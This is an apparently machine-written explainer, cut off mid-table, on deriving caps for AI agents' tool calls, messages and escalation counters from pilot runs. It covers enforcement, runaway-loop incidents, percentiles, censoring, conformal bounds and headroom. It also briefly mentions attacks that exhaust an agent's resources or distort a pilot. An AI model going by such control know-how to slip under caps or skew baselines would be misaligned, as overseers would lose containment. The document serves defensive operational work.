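# Setting runtime limits on AI agents from pilot data: tool-call caps, message caps and escalation thresholds

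## What runtime limits count, and what happens when one is reached

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, with the model choosing each step. Runtime limits cap how many outside functions an agent may call while it works, how many messages it may send, and how many suspicious events it may accumulate before software stops it or brings in a person. Operators set these limits mainly to contain faults and runaway costs, and also as one defence against attackers.

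Operators commonly choose limits by running a pilot, a trial that records the agent at ordinary work. Suppose 99 percent of pilot runs, each being one execution of the agent on one task, needed no more than 40 calls to outside functions. The operator takes this 99th percentile, adds 20 percent headroom and sets the cap at 48. A hard cap stops any run that attempts a 49th call, while a soft cap only raises an alert. This method is engineering practice and has no single founding paper. Its closest precedents are the rate limits that web services place on their clients and the margins that computing centres add to measured demand when they plan capacity.

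### The agent loop and the place of the limit

A language model only produces text. Surrounding software, which engineers often call a harness, turns that text into action by repeating a short cycle:

1. The harness sends the model the task and a list of available tools, such as a search, a database query or a shell command. This is a model call.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a request that names a tool and its inputs.
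3. The harness executes the request, which makes it a tool call, and adds the result to the text so far.
4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, and the cycle starts again.

Messages to people or other agents are usually sent the same way, with the model's output giving the recipient and text and the harness delivering the message. The run ends when the model returns a final answer, but nothing in the cycle guarantees that it will return one.

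An AI agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of about $50,000 at an international financial firm. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultancy. Churchill (2026) retells it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, drawing on news coverage by Pogorelec (2026) in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The agent was sorting out discrepancies in the firm's accounts. One record contained a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool that should have reformatted the record broke down. The agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour and disrupting live business transactions. No attacker was involved. The calls cost a little over $3 each on average, so a hard cap of 48 calls would have held the loss to roughly $160, if they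 all cost about the same.

An operator could write "use at most 48 tool calls" into the model's instructions. Ye and Tan (2026) call this soft enforcement in *Agent Contracts*, a formal framework for limiting what agents consume. They cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight budget stated in the prompt. Under hard enforcement, separate software counts the calls and halts the run regardless of the model's output. Only hard enforcement guarantees a stop, but the two can work together, since a model that is told its remaining budget can shorten its work to fit.

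*AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for general-purpose agents, uses a typical arrangement. A proxy between the agent and the model counts every model request and blocks any that would exceed the limit, while a separate guard counts every tool call that reaches the environment. Tool requests that fail before execution, such as those naming a tool that does not exist, go into a separate log. An agent stuck producing malformed tool requests would therefore use up model calls without adding to the count of executed tool calls, so a tool-call cap alone would never end the run.

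### Kinds of limit

Most runtime limits belong to one of five kinds.

- A cap per run bounds the total for one task. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a study of attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows each run 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, while its overall token budget (tokens are the units in which models read and write text) comes from validation runs.
- A rate bounds the count in a time window. Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for the company's agent governance software, uses a "token bucket", whose tokens are permits and have nothing to do with text. A standard agent's bucket holds 40 permits and gains 20 a second. Each request takes one, and an empty bucket means refusal, so the agent may burst briefly but not for long.
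- A cap per tool bounds the use of one function, usually a costly or risky one. In one experiment Ye and Tan allow a research agent six web searches.
- A message cap bounds what the agent sends to people or other agents. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days, until a $47,000 invoice alerted their operator. A tool-call cap might have missed that exchange, because a request for clarification need not involve a tool.
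- An anomaly count, or escalation counter, adds up refused or suspicious events instead of ordinary work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, counts refusals in this way.

Rate limits and limits on totals guard against different faults. The tightest default in Microsoft's tutorial, for new and untrusted agents, is five requests a second with a burst of ten. That allows about 18,000 requests in an hour, more than the accounting agent is reported to have made. A limit on the total per run would have caught the accounting loop early. But the count resets with every new run, so a user who starts a hundred runs gets a hundred allowances. Operators can prevent this by counting across all the runs of a principal, meaning the user, account or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. Microsoft's software partly addresses the problem with a second bucket that all agents share.

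Permissions, not these counts, determine which actions an agent may take. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime system for agents, states that a budget "limits how much otherwise-admissible work may run; it does not authorize that work". Ye and Tan likewise separate an agent's list of skills from its resources, so that an agent engaged for data analysis cannot call a payment service even if it has budget left and can technically reach the service. The accounting agent lacked both controls. Because it had direct write access to internal billing databases, a formatting fault disrupted real transactions. Churchill argues that an agent able only to propose corrections could not have disrupted them, however long it looped.

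Spending limits are another control, but they react more slowly than call caps because billing data lag. According to InfoQ (2026), the activity log of Amazon's cloud service AWS records a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data a day later. A call count is available immediately, while a spending alert would have reached the accounting agent's operator long after the hour was over. The price of a call also varies with its length and the service behind it, so 48 calls may cost a few cents or several hundred dollars.

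### Responses to a reached limit

The mildest response is an alert, where the software records the event and notifies someone while the run continues. The next mildest is a signal to slow down, which Microsoft's rate limiter sends when an agent has used 80 percent of its capacity, before it refuses anything. Ye and Tan suggest a similar warning at 80 percent of a budget. With the cap of 48 calls, that warning would come at the 39th. This is below the pilot's 99th percentile, so more than one in a hundred ordinary runs would trigger it.

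The software can also refuse a single call and let the run continue. The model receives an error in place of a result, and may try another route or repeat the request. Microsoft's version returns the number of seconds to wait. Refusal suits a rate limit, because the call can succeed after a wait. It suits a cap per run less well, because once the run has used its 48 calls, every later request fails and the agent can only finish with what it has.

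Two stronger responses are to pause the run or to end it. When the harness pauses a run, it keeps the state and asks a person whether to extend the limit. This saves the work already done but requires someone to answer. Microsoft's kill switch ends the run immediately, records a reason such as repeated rate-limit violations, and rolls back any half-completed steps. Rollback can't undo some actions, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

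Numerical limits appeal to operators because they fix the moment of decision in advance, regardless of whether the model judges that it is making progress. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, describes budgets as "a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate, or roll back".

### Many calls and one call

Ye and Tan define the mechanism formally. Each resource i, such as tokens, searches or calls, has a budget b_i, and c_i(t) is the amount the agent has consumed by time t. The agent stays within its contract as long as c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every resource. A monitor updates the totals after each action and ends the run when any total reaches its budget (c_i ≥ b_i). The two conditions overlap when consumption exactly equals the budget, so an implementer has to decide what happens in that case. A cap of 48 can mean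 that the run ends after the 48th call, or that the 48th call goes through and the software refuses the 49th. The pilot example uses the second reading.

A monitor that checks the budget after each action can prevent the next model call but not the one that exceeds the budget, because nobody knows how many tokens a call will consume until it returns. Ye and Tan acknowledge this structural weakness. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had consumed 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, measured the same effect in a commercial-style gateway that observes cost only after each call. The average overshoot equalled the cost of the call that exceeded the budget. The cost breaker in *Persistent Billable State* (2026), a study of attacks that run up a victim's bill, also stops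 later calls but not the one that triggers it.

Counting calls avoids the problem because each call adds exactly one, so software can check the new total against the cap before making the call. The nearest equivalent for tokens and money is a reservation. *Agent libOS* reserves the most a call could use before sending it, then replaces that amount with what the call actually used. This method depends on a good estimate. In *Token Budgets*, one version of the software reserved too little for prompts that included tools, while another measured the whole message and refused the over-budget call before it cost anything.

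Even an exact count, checked before each call runs, doesn't measure what the call does. A call that deletes a customer database counts as one call out of 48, and it may be the first. Caps limit damage that grows with repetition, and the damage from the accounting loop was entirely of this kind. To prevent a single harmful action, the operator has to rely on permissions or on a check of that action before it runs.

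### Hard caps by default

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services which charge by usage should cut customers off at a set amount unless they tick a prominent checkbox to remove the cap and accept the charges. He considers warning emails inadequate because a faulty service can spend several thousand dollars more while the owner sleeps through a message sent at midnight. The accounting case supports his argument, since the whole loss took less than an hour. Providers have begun to offer caps. Google Cloud introduced them in July 2026, and in September AWS began offering some customers a monthly limit that pauses a project once it is reached.

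Willison also addresses the main objection, that businesses do not want their applications to return errors because of a budget. He expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. That is a guess, though a plausible one for large bills, and he is writing about monthly spending. The objection is stronger for a cap on tool calls, which cuts off individual tasks, often when little money is at stake.

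In Ye and Tan's largest experiment, two agents, one writing code and one reviewing it, attempted 70 programming problems twice: once with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the tighter limits, average consumption fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the number of solved problems fell from 42 to 37. The drop in solved problems was not statistically significant, but a sample of 70 is too small to rule out a real one. The token budget cannot have directly caused the saving, because the reported variance among the limited runs is too small for any of them to have come near 50,000 tokens. The saving came from the tighter limits on rounds and model calls, together with prompts that showed the agents their remaining budget.

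How often a hard cap cuts off legitimate work depends on its size, and published caps differ widely. *Persistent Billable State* has three presets, which allow 10, 15 or 30 tool calls in total, while *Bounded Autonomy* allows 400. All three presets would cut off some ordinary runs of the agent in the pilot example, which can need 40 calls, while a cap of 400 would let a faulty run make ten times that many. In November 2026, the widest output limits planned for *AGIBenchmark* truncated successful work by models that reason at length. Its developers discovered this by watching their own agents run, as one would in a pilot, and raised both limits before freezing them.

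## What a pilot trace measures and what it leaves out

A pilot trace records the tool calls, messages and results of one run. Before taking a percentile, the operator has to decide which runs to include, which events to count, and what stretch of work each count covers. Any of these decisions can change the cap by far more than the 20 percent headroom added at the end.

### Runs, sessions, tasks and minutes

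*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 43 developers' everyday use of two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The 99th percentile was 4 tool calls per step, 113 per request and 1,438 per session. A step is one model call and the tools it requests, a request covers everything from a user's instruction to the agent's final answer, and a session is a conversation that can contain many requests. An operator who applied the session figure to single requests would set the cap nearly thirteen times too high.

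Datasets define a "session" differently, so two with similar averages per session can differ widely in tool calls per execution. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of programming agents working on public code at GitHub. It counts each execution of the agent as a session and found an average of 45.6 tool calls. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 43.6 calls per session in Microsoft's logs of GitHub Copilot, where a session is a whole conversation. A single execution in those logs averages only 7.6 calls. Developers in the *AgentLogs* data also often send the agent back to the same piece of work, which raises the average there to about 78 calls per task.

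Setting a cap per run requires counts for each execution, whatever the dataset calls an execution. Setting a rate limit requires counts per minute or second, and setting a cap on a principal requires totals across all of that principal's runs. Some software counts a different unit. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, describes a limit on "turns", which are passes through the agent loop, and the model can request several tools in one pass. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a dataset of agents developing research ideas, model messages that requested tools requested 3.27 on average and 13 at most. At 13 per pass, a limit of ten passes could allow 130 calls.

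The operator also has to sample whole runs, which requires a run identifier on every logged event. For part of *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from its public API because it could not reliably link customers' requests into sessions. It acknowledges that this sample over-represents long workflows. A sampled call is 100 times as likely to come from a given 100-call run as from a given one-call run.

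### One trace, several counts

Suppose an agent has to check deliveries from five suppliers and warn the people affected by delays. In this invented run it makes nine passes through the loop:

1. It requests five database queries at once, and one times out.
2. It repeats the failed query, which now succeeds.
3. It starts a sub-agent, a second agent working on its behalf, which makes six searches.
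4. It requests a tool that does not exist, and the harness rejects the request.
5. It sends one email to four people.
6. In each of the next three passes, it sends a message to a scheduling agent.
7. In the ninth pass, it returns its final answer.

Each email or message goes out through a tool call.

| What the operator counts | Count |
|---|---|
| Passes through the main agent's loop | 9 |
| Main agent's successful tool calls | 10 |
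| Main agent's executed tool calls, including the failed query | 11 |
| Main agent's tool requests, including the rejected one | 12 |
| Tool requests by both agents | 18 |
| Messages sent | 4 |
| Messages, counted once per recipient | 7 |
| Most messages to any one recipient | 3 |

If the instruction to the sub-agent also counts as a message, the message counts of 4 and 7 become 5 and 8. The rate of tool requests also depends on the time window used to measure it. The run averages fewer than two requests a minute over ten minutes, but if the sub-agent starts and finishes its searches within one minute, that minute contains at least seven.

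What to count depends on the harm the limit is meant to contain. A cost cap should include failed calls and sub-agents' calls, because the operator pays for them too. A cap on messages sent would still allow one email to a thousand people, so a limit on unwanted mail should count recipients. Counting messages between each pair of agents works best for catching two agents stuck in conversation, like the pair that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification.

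The pilot and the live limit have to use the same counting rule, whatever it is. If the pilot log records only the main agent's successful calls, this run counts as 10 calls, and 20 percent headroom gives a cap of 12. A live counter that includes both agents' requests would then stop the same run well before its 18th request.

Published counts differ in what they include. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from earlier tasks, counts explicit requests, including failed ones, but leaves out automatic memory loading and background review. That suits a study of the model's choices, but a cost cap would also need to include both.

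Anomaly counts are just as sensitive to what is included. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform on which agents help to build recommendation systems. Over 78 days, the platform logged 1,624 commands, of which 21.4 percent did not succeed. About 83 of the unsuccessful commands were checks that correctly reported that some data were not ready yet. If these checks are not counted as errors, the error rate falls to 16.3 percent. An escalation counter that included them would move an agent closer to being stopped each time it had to wait for data.

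### CheckerBench's pilot of 300 runs

*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually detailed pilot of agents that write checkers, which are programs that search source code for a particular kind of security flaw. The pilot has 300 admitted runs, one per task. Each tool call is identified by its session and its own identifier, so a duplicated log entry counts once. The count includes failed calls, calls with no recorded result, and explicit requests to load a "skill", a package of reusable guidance.

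Removing duplicates this way works only if identifiers are unique within a session. In *IdeaTrail*, 723 runs reused identifiers, so this method would have deleted 8,464 genuine calls, about 7 percent of the total.

The distribution of tool calls in the CheckerBench pilot has one peak and a longer tail on the right:

| Tool calls | Runs |
|---|---|
| 20–49 | 32 |
| 50–69 | 123 |
| 70–89 | 83 |
| 90–109 | 42 |
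| 110–129 | 17 |
| 130–159 | 3 |

The 99th percentile is the 297th run in ascending order of calls, which used between 120 and 129. With 20 percent headroom, the cap would be roughly 150.

That cap would suit only a narrow kind of work. He and colleagues admitted a run only if its checker passed their tests and the agent had taken at least 40 steps. After a failed attempt, a person diagnosed the problem and revised the prompt, and the agent could try again up to twice. The pilot therefore covers only long, successful runs, some of them with human help, and omits the calls spent on failed attempts. Counted by model messages, 56 of the admitted runs had fewer than 40 turns, because the step counts come from separate records that define a step differently.

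### Runs that a limit cut short

Thirteen of the 300 runs ended at the spending limit after their checkers had passed. Their call counts are what statisticians call censored. A run that stopped at 70 calls shows only that the agent would have made at least 70. The agent may have been about to finish, since its checker already worked, or it may have gone on testing for another hundred calls.

Thirteen runs are 4.3 percent of the pilot, so they could change the 99th percentile, which depends on the top 1 percent. The published histogram does not mark these runs. If one of them stopped below 130 calls but would have continued past 130, the 99th percentile would be at least 130. If four would have reached 200 calls, it would be at least 200.

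Treating censored runs, those cut short by a limit, as complete makes the percentile too low. Dropping them usually does too, because long runs are the most likely to hit a limit. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, uses the data from each censored run up to the point where it stopped. It assumes that the run would have continued like the others still going at that point. That assumption is doubtful under a spending limit, because runs with expensive calls stop first. Raising the pilot's limits until hardly any run reaches them, with someone watching the spending, is more reliable.

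A call limit used during the pilot can largely determine the new cap. If the pilot stops any run that reaches 60 calls, the recorded 99th percentile cannot exceed 60, and a new cap set 20% above it cannot exceed 72, even if many tasks need 100 calls.

Censoring was more common in CheckerBench's main experiment, which gave each run 50 minutes. He and colleagues analysed 4,360 failed runs and found that 25 percent had exhausted their budget, the largest category of failure. Some of these would probably have succeeded with more time, because about 7 percent of all successes came in the last ten minutes. The reported average of 54 tool calls covers only successful runs, so it leaves out every run that failed for lack of time.

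### Faults recorded as normal, and tasks that are too easy

Runaway loops and attacks distort a pilot in the other direction. In a pilot of 300 runs where ordinary work never needs more than 40 calls, three runs that loop to 400 calls leave the 99th percentile at 40 or below. If a fourth run loops, the 297th run ranked by number of calls is a looping one, so the percentile jumps to 400 and the cap becomes 480. Bad runs can make up 1 percent of the pilot without pushing the percentile above the ordinary range, but beyond that they determine its value, whether they are accidents or an attacker planted them.

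Deciding which runs are bad takes judgement. In the Copilot logs, Liu and colleagues classified 9.1 percent of executions as long loops with failures. These typically made 36 model calls and 34 batches of tool calls, compared with 7 batches in the most common type of execution. Loops this common would largely determine the 99th percentile. But when they inspected individual traces, they found agents working through failed builds and missing software before reaching a solution, which is ordinary programming.

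An operator can read the longest few percent of traces and remove those with an identified fault or attack. Removing runs merely because they are long would also remove the legitimate long runs that the cap depends on. A broken tool needs a different fix, because retries lengthen many runs slightly. Unless the operator repairs the tool and repeats the pilot, the cap will be too loose.

A cap based on easy pilot tasks will be too tight. Developers often test agents on benchmarks, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a typical benchmark task is a single, narrowly defined problem, equivalent to one request in a real project. Some benchmarks also restrict the agent to one tool, which changes the pattern of calls. Copilot conversations averaged 23 to 29 tool calls on weekdays and 28 to 34 at weekends, so a pilot run only during office hours could also miss some of the heavier use.

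### Different tasks under one percentile

Suppose the pilot used to set the cap of 48 had 1,000 runs, of which 950 were lookups, such as finding an order's status, and 50 were research reports. Every lookup took five tool calls or fewer. Forty of the reports took between 15 and 40 calls, and the other ten took more, up to 90.

The pooled 99th percentile is the 990th run when runs are sorted by number of calls. The 950 lookups come first, then the 40 shorter reports, so the 990th run is a report that needed 40 calls, and the cap is 48. If six of the ten longest reports needed more than 48 calls, the cap would stop 12 percent of all research reports. These false alarms would be only 0.6 percent of all runs, so an operator watching the overall rate would see nothing wrong. A lookup caught in a loop could still make 48 calls, almost ten times what any normal lookup needed.

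Separate caps for lookups and reports fix both problems. Lookups would get a cap of 6 and reports a cap near 100, though 50 reports are too few to set that figure precisely. Separate caps also protect against changes in the mix of work. If reports grew from 5 to 20 percent of runs, the pooled cap's false alarms would rise from 0.6 to 2.4 percent of runs, even though neither kind of task had changed.

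Setting separate caps for lookups and research requires a reliable way to classify a task before it starts. If the agent or the user chooses the label, they can get the larger cap by labeling a lookup as research. Classifying tasks by the application that sent the request is safer if each application handles only one kind of work.

### Repeated runs of the same task

An operator short of tasks may run each one several times. The repeats add some information that a single run would miss, because agents vary a good deal from run to run on the same task. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran the same prompts on the same code ten times, and the run with the most input tokens in a group typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest.

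But repeats say nothing about tasks outside the pilot. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variance between tasks, σ_b², from the variance between repeats of one task, σ_w². The intraclass correlation is the share that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The paper applies this to agents' scores, but it works equally well for call counts. With n tasks and T repeats of each, a standard formula gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the average equally well:

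effective runs = nT / (1 + (T − 1) × ICC)

Thirty tasks run ten times each give 300 traces. If the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5, those traces carry about as much information as 55 independent runs, and if it is 1, only as much as 30. Repeated runs can distort a high percentile more than an average. If one task is much harder than the rest, its ten runs produce the ten highest values of the 300, and the 99th percentile describes only that task.

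### How long to collect data, and which metrics

AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent. Its metrics include the number of reasoning iterations, how often the agent selects each tool, and the rates of escalation and task completion. AWS offers the period as a rule of thumb, without supporting data. Two weeks would cover the difference between weekdays and weekends, but could miss the end of the month, when an accounting agent is probably busiest. AWS also favours updating baselines as normal behaviour changes, rather than keeping limits fixed after deployment.

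The useful metrics depend on the agent. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that generic thresholds produce either false alarms or missed detections. It suggests tracking outgoing email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, commits (saved code changes) and commands executed for a programming agent, and queries and cross-table joins for a data-analysis agent. If a support agent that normally opens one customer's record opens 30 customers' records in 30 calls, it stays well within a cap of 48 calls, but tracking its retrievals would make the change obvious.

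For groups of agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* adds message rates between agents, error rates for each pair, and changes in which agents communicate. It advises taking these baselines during normal operation. A pilot that runs each agent alone would miss them, because the agents exchange messages only when they work together.

### How fast the tail moves

Even a clean and representative pilot describes only the period in which it ran. Anthropic's study of autonomy tracked how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

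The length of the longest turns rose smoothly across model releases, so new models probably don't explain all of the increase. Anthropic suggests that experienced users increasingly trusted the agent with more ambitious work and that the product was improving. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have brought more tightly defined tasks. A change in who uses the agent can therefore lengthen or shorten the longest turns, even if the operator changes nothing.

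Call counts may not track these durations exactly, because a faster model makes more calls in the same time. Users also interrupted between 5 and 9 percent of turns, depending on their experience, so the full length of those turns is unknown. Still, the change was large compared with ordinary headroom. A time limit set in October at the 99.9th percentile plus 20 percent would have been at most 30 minutes. By early January, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, and an operator who monitored only the median would have had no warning.

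## From the 99th percentile to a cap: sample size and headroom

A cap has to be based on the longest runs in a pilot, and a pilot contains few of them. In a pilot of 100 runs, a single run determines the 99th percentile. Operators add headroom partly to cover this uncertainty, but whether 20 percent is enough depends on how quickly runs become rarer as they get longer, which a small pilot can't show.

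### The percentile as a rank

Sort the n counts from smallest to largest and write x(k) for the kth. Statisticians call x(k) the kth order statistic. The empirical 99th percentile is x(k) with

k = 0.99n, rounded up

so it is the 99th value of 100, the 297th of 300 or the 990th of 1,000.

Some software interpolates between neighbouring values, and the choice of formula can change the cap substantially. Suppose the two longest of 100 runs took 40 and 90 calls. The rank rule gives 40, Excel's PERCENTILE.INC gives 40.5, and Excel's PERCENTILE.EXC gives 89.5. After 20 percent headroom, the cap is 48 in the first two cases and 107 in the third.

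The operator wants the true 99th percentile, q, the value that 99 percent of all runs of this kind would not exceed. Each pilot run has a 1 percent chance of exceeding q, so the chance that all 100 runs fall below it is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. In that case, even a cap set at the longest pilot run would stop more than 1 percent of normal runs.

For other ranks the answer comes from the binomial distribution, as the documentation of the statistics software JMP (2025) sets out. The value x(k) reaches q only if at least n − k + 1 pilot runs do, so

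confidence that x(k) ≥ q = P(Binomial(n, 0.99) ≤ k − 1)

When 300 runs are ranked from lowest to highest, the 297th has only a 35 percent chance of being at or above the true 99th percentile. For the 990th of 1,000 runs, the chance is 42 percent. The usual estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### How many runs a pilot needs

To be 95 percent confident that the longest pilot run reaches q, an operator needs 1 − 0.99^n to be at least 0.95. Paradžik derives the answer, 299 runs, in a blog post on sample sizes. The general formula is

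n = log(1 − confidence) / log(coverage), rounded up

where coverage is the share of runs that the cap should let through. Extra confidence is fairly cheap: 99.9 percent confidence takes 688 runs. Extra coverage is expensive, because estimating the 99.9th percentile with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995.

With a larger pilot, the operator doesn't have to rely on the longest run. Among 1,000 runs, the fifth longest (the 996th in order) reaches q with about 97 percent confidence. In the earlier pilot of lookups and research reports, the 990th run took 40 calls and six reports took more than 48. The 996th run is one of those six, so the cap of 48 is below the 95 percent confidence bound, even though it includes 20 percent headroom.

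The CheckerBench pilot's 300 runs of agents writing security checkers only just meet the minimum sample size. The confidence bound is the longest run, which used between 130 and 159 calls. The cap of roughly 150 falls in the same range, so sampling error alone could use up the headroom.

Statistics textbooks usually call this bound a tolerance bound. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals* equates a one-sided tolerance bound with a one-sided confidence limit on a percentile. Ranks are a popular way to calculate it because they require no assumption about the shape of the distribution. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Tolerance intervals*, only order statistics (the sample values in sorted order) have this property when the data are continuous.

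Call counts are whole numbers, and NCSS advises against using the method on such data because the formula assumes a continuous distribution. For an upper bound, however, ties can only increase the share of runs at or below the bound, so the real confidence is at least the calculated figure.

Dependence between runs is a more serious problem. If 300 traces come from 30 tasks run ten times each, and the repeats of a task always use the same number of calls, the chance that all 300 traces fall below q is 74 percent, compared with 5 percent if the runs are independent.

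### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction offers a simple way to choose the rank. Suppose the n pilot runs and the next live run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their n + 1 counts is equally likely. The live run then has the same chance of taking each place from first to last, so it exceeds x(k) with probability at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). To keep this at or below a target α, the operator chooses

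k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For a 1 percent target, a pilot of 99 runs gives k = 99, the longest run. With fewer than 99 runs, k is larger than the number of runs, so no value from the pilot can support the guarantee. With 300 runs k is 298, and with 1,000 runs it is 991, in each case one place above the ordinary 99th percentile.

The minimum of 99 runs is so much lower than 299 because the conformal guarantee holds only on average. If many operators each ran a 99-run pilot and set the cap at the longest run, their caps would stop an average of 1 percent of future runs. But 37 percent of the operators would have a cap that stops more than 1 percent, and about 5 percent would have one that stops more than 3 percent. An operator with 299 runs can be 95 percent confident that the cap stops no more than 1 percent.

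Both guarantees assume that future runs resemble the pilot. A new model, new users or a different mix of tasks breaks that assumption, however large the pilot was. Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled in length in about three months, and nobody could have predicted that by choosing a different rank in an October pilot.

One remedy is to keep adjusting the bound after deployment. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, predict an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need for each new task. They build on adaptive conformal inference, a method by Gibbs and Candès that updates the bound after every task:

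τ(next) = τ + η(α − e)

τ is the tail level used to choose the bound, so a smaller τ means a higher bound. The error e is 1 if the run exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. With α at 1 percent, one overrun lowers τ by as much as 99 runs within the bound raise it, so the bound settles at a level that about one run in a hundred exceeds.

With a hard cap at the bound, e is known for every run that finishes or reaches the cap. If a user or a spending limit ends a run sooner, nobody knows whether it would have exceeded the bound. Lotan and colleagues propose continuing a random selection of these interrupted runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. They weight each overrun found there by the inverse of the run's chance of selection, so if one interrupted run in four is continued, each overrun counts four times. Their method, PROBE, also corrects for the runs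 that are not continued. In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE came closer to the target than a simpler calibrated method and gave tighter bounds.

An operator would have to adapt PROBE before using it for caps, because it counts interactions until the agent succeeds and treats a task that the agent never solves as needing infinitely many. If an agent can't solve 5 percent of its tasks, no finite bound will cover 99 percent of them. For a cap, the operator would instead count calls until the run ends, whether or not it succeeds. Continual adjustment also has a drawback, because if a broken tool lengthens every run, the overruns raise the bound until the faulty runs fit under it.

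### False alarms across runs, caps and time

If an agent makes 10,000 normal runs a day, a cap that stops 1 percent of them stops 100 a day. With each stop, a user loses some work or a reviewer loses some time.

Agents also usually have several caps at once. If ten caps each stop 1 percent of normal runs, and do so independently, the share of runs stopped by at least one is

1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6 percent

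or about 960 of the 10,000. Real limits overlap, because a run with many tool calls also tends to use many tokens and take a long time. If all ten caps stopped exactly the same runs, the total would stay at 1 percent. It can't exceed 10 percent, whatever the overlap.

To guarantee a total of 1 percent without knowing the overlap, an operator could allow each cap 0.1 percent. But that requires at least 999 pilot runs under the conformal rule, or 2,995 for 95 percent confidence. A cheaper method uses the pilot to measure the caps together:

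1. Set ten preliminary caps from one half of the pilot.
2. For each run in the other half, divide each count by its cap and keep the largest of the ten ratios.
3. Apply the conformal rule to these ratios and multiply all ten caps by the result.

If the chosen ratio is 1.3, every cap rises by 30 percent. The second half needs only 99 runs for a total target of 1 percent, because each run now contributes a single number.

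Repeated checks over time have the same effect as multiple caps. Suppose an operator sets a rate limit at the 99th percentile of calls per ten-minute period. An hour-long run contains six periods, so if they are independent, it has a 5.9 percent chance of exceeding the limit at least once. The chance for an eight-hour run is 38 percent. Busy periods tend to cluster within the same runs, which lowers these figures, but the operator should still take the percentile across runs, using the call count from each run's busiest period, instead of pooling all periods.

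### Three forms of headroom

Headroom can be a fixed addition, a multiplier or a number of standard deviations. If the 99th percentile is 40 calls, adding eight calls and adding 20 percent both give a cap of 48, but the two methods give different caps for other tasks. A lookup that needs at most five calls would get a cap of 13 with the fixed addition and 6 with the multiplier. A report with a 99th percentile of 90 calls would get 98 with the fixed addition and 108 with the multiplier.

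A fixed addition suits faults that add the same number of calls to any run, such as an outage after which a tool needs up to four retries. A cap of 6 leaves room for only one retry in a lookup that normally takes five calls. A multiplier is better for variation that grows with the size of the task, such as the number of documents a research agent has to read. An operator who expects both can calculate both caps and use the larger, which gives 13 for lookups and 108 for reports.

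The third form usually sets the cap at the mean plus two or three standard deviations. A small pilot estimates the mean more reliably than the 99th percentile, but the share of runs above the cap then depends on the shape of the distribution. If the cap is three standard deviations above the mean, 0.13 percent of runs exceed it under a normal distribution, but 1.8 percent do under an exponential one, which has a longer tail. Without any assumption about shape, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 10 percent.

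Published margins vary. *Bounded Autonomy* adds only 2 percent, but it adds this to a prediction for each task rather than to one percentile for all tasks. Margins can also accumulate unnoticed when several parts of a system each add their own. *Pod resizing*, a documentation page from the software hosting company Xano, describes how Xano's software added 15 percent to a percentile of measured use and then divided the result by a target utilization of 70 percent. The combined overhead was 64 percent (1.15/0.7 ≈ 1.64), and Xano removed the division.

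### What 20 percent leaves over the cap

The effect of a 20 percent margin can be calculated if the distribution is known. If calls per run are normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 5, the 99th percentile is 31.6 calls. Adding the margin gives a cap of 38, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and only about 0.02 percent of runs would exceed it.

In an exponential distribution, the share of runs above x is e^(−x/mean). The 99th percentile is the point where this share is 0.01, and multiplying x by 1.2 raises the share to the power 1.2:

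0.01^1.2 = 0.4 percent

A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail. The share of runs above x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest possible value and a is the tail index, with a lower index meaning more very long runs. For an index of 2, a 20 percent margin leaves

0.01 / 1.2² = 0.7 percent

| Distribution of calls per run | Runs over the cap with 20% headroom | Stops in 10,000 runs | Headroom needed to stop only 0.1% |
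|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 20, standard deviation 5 | 0.02% | 2 | 12% |
| Exponential | 0.4% | 40 | 50% |
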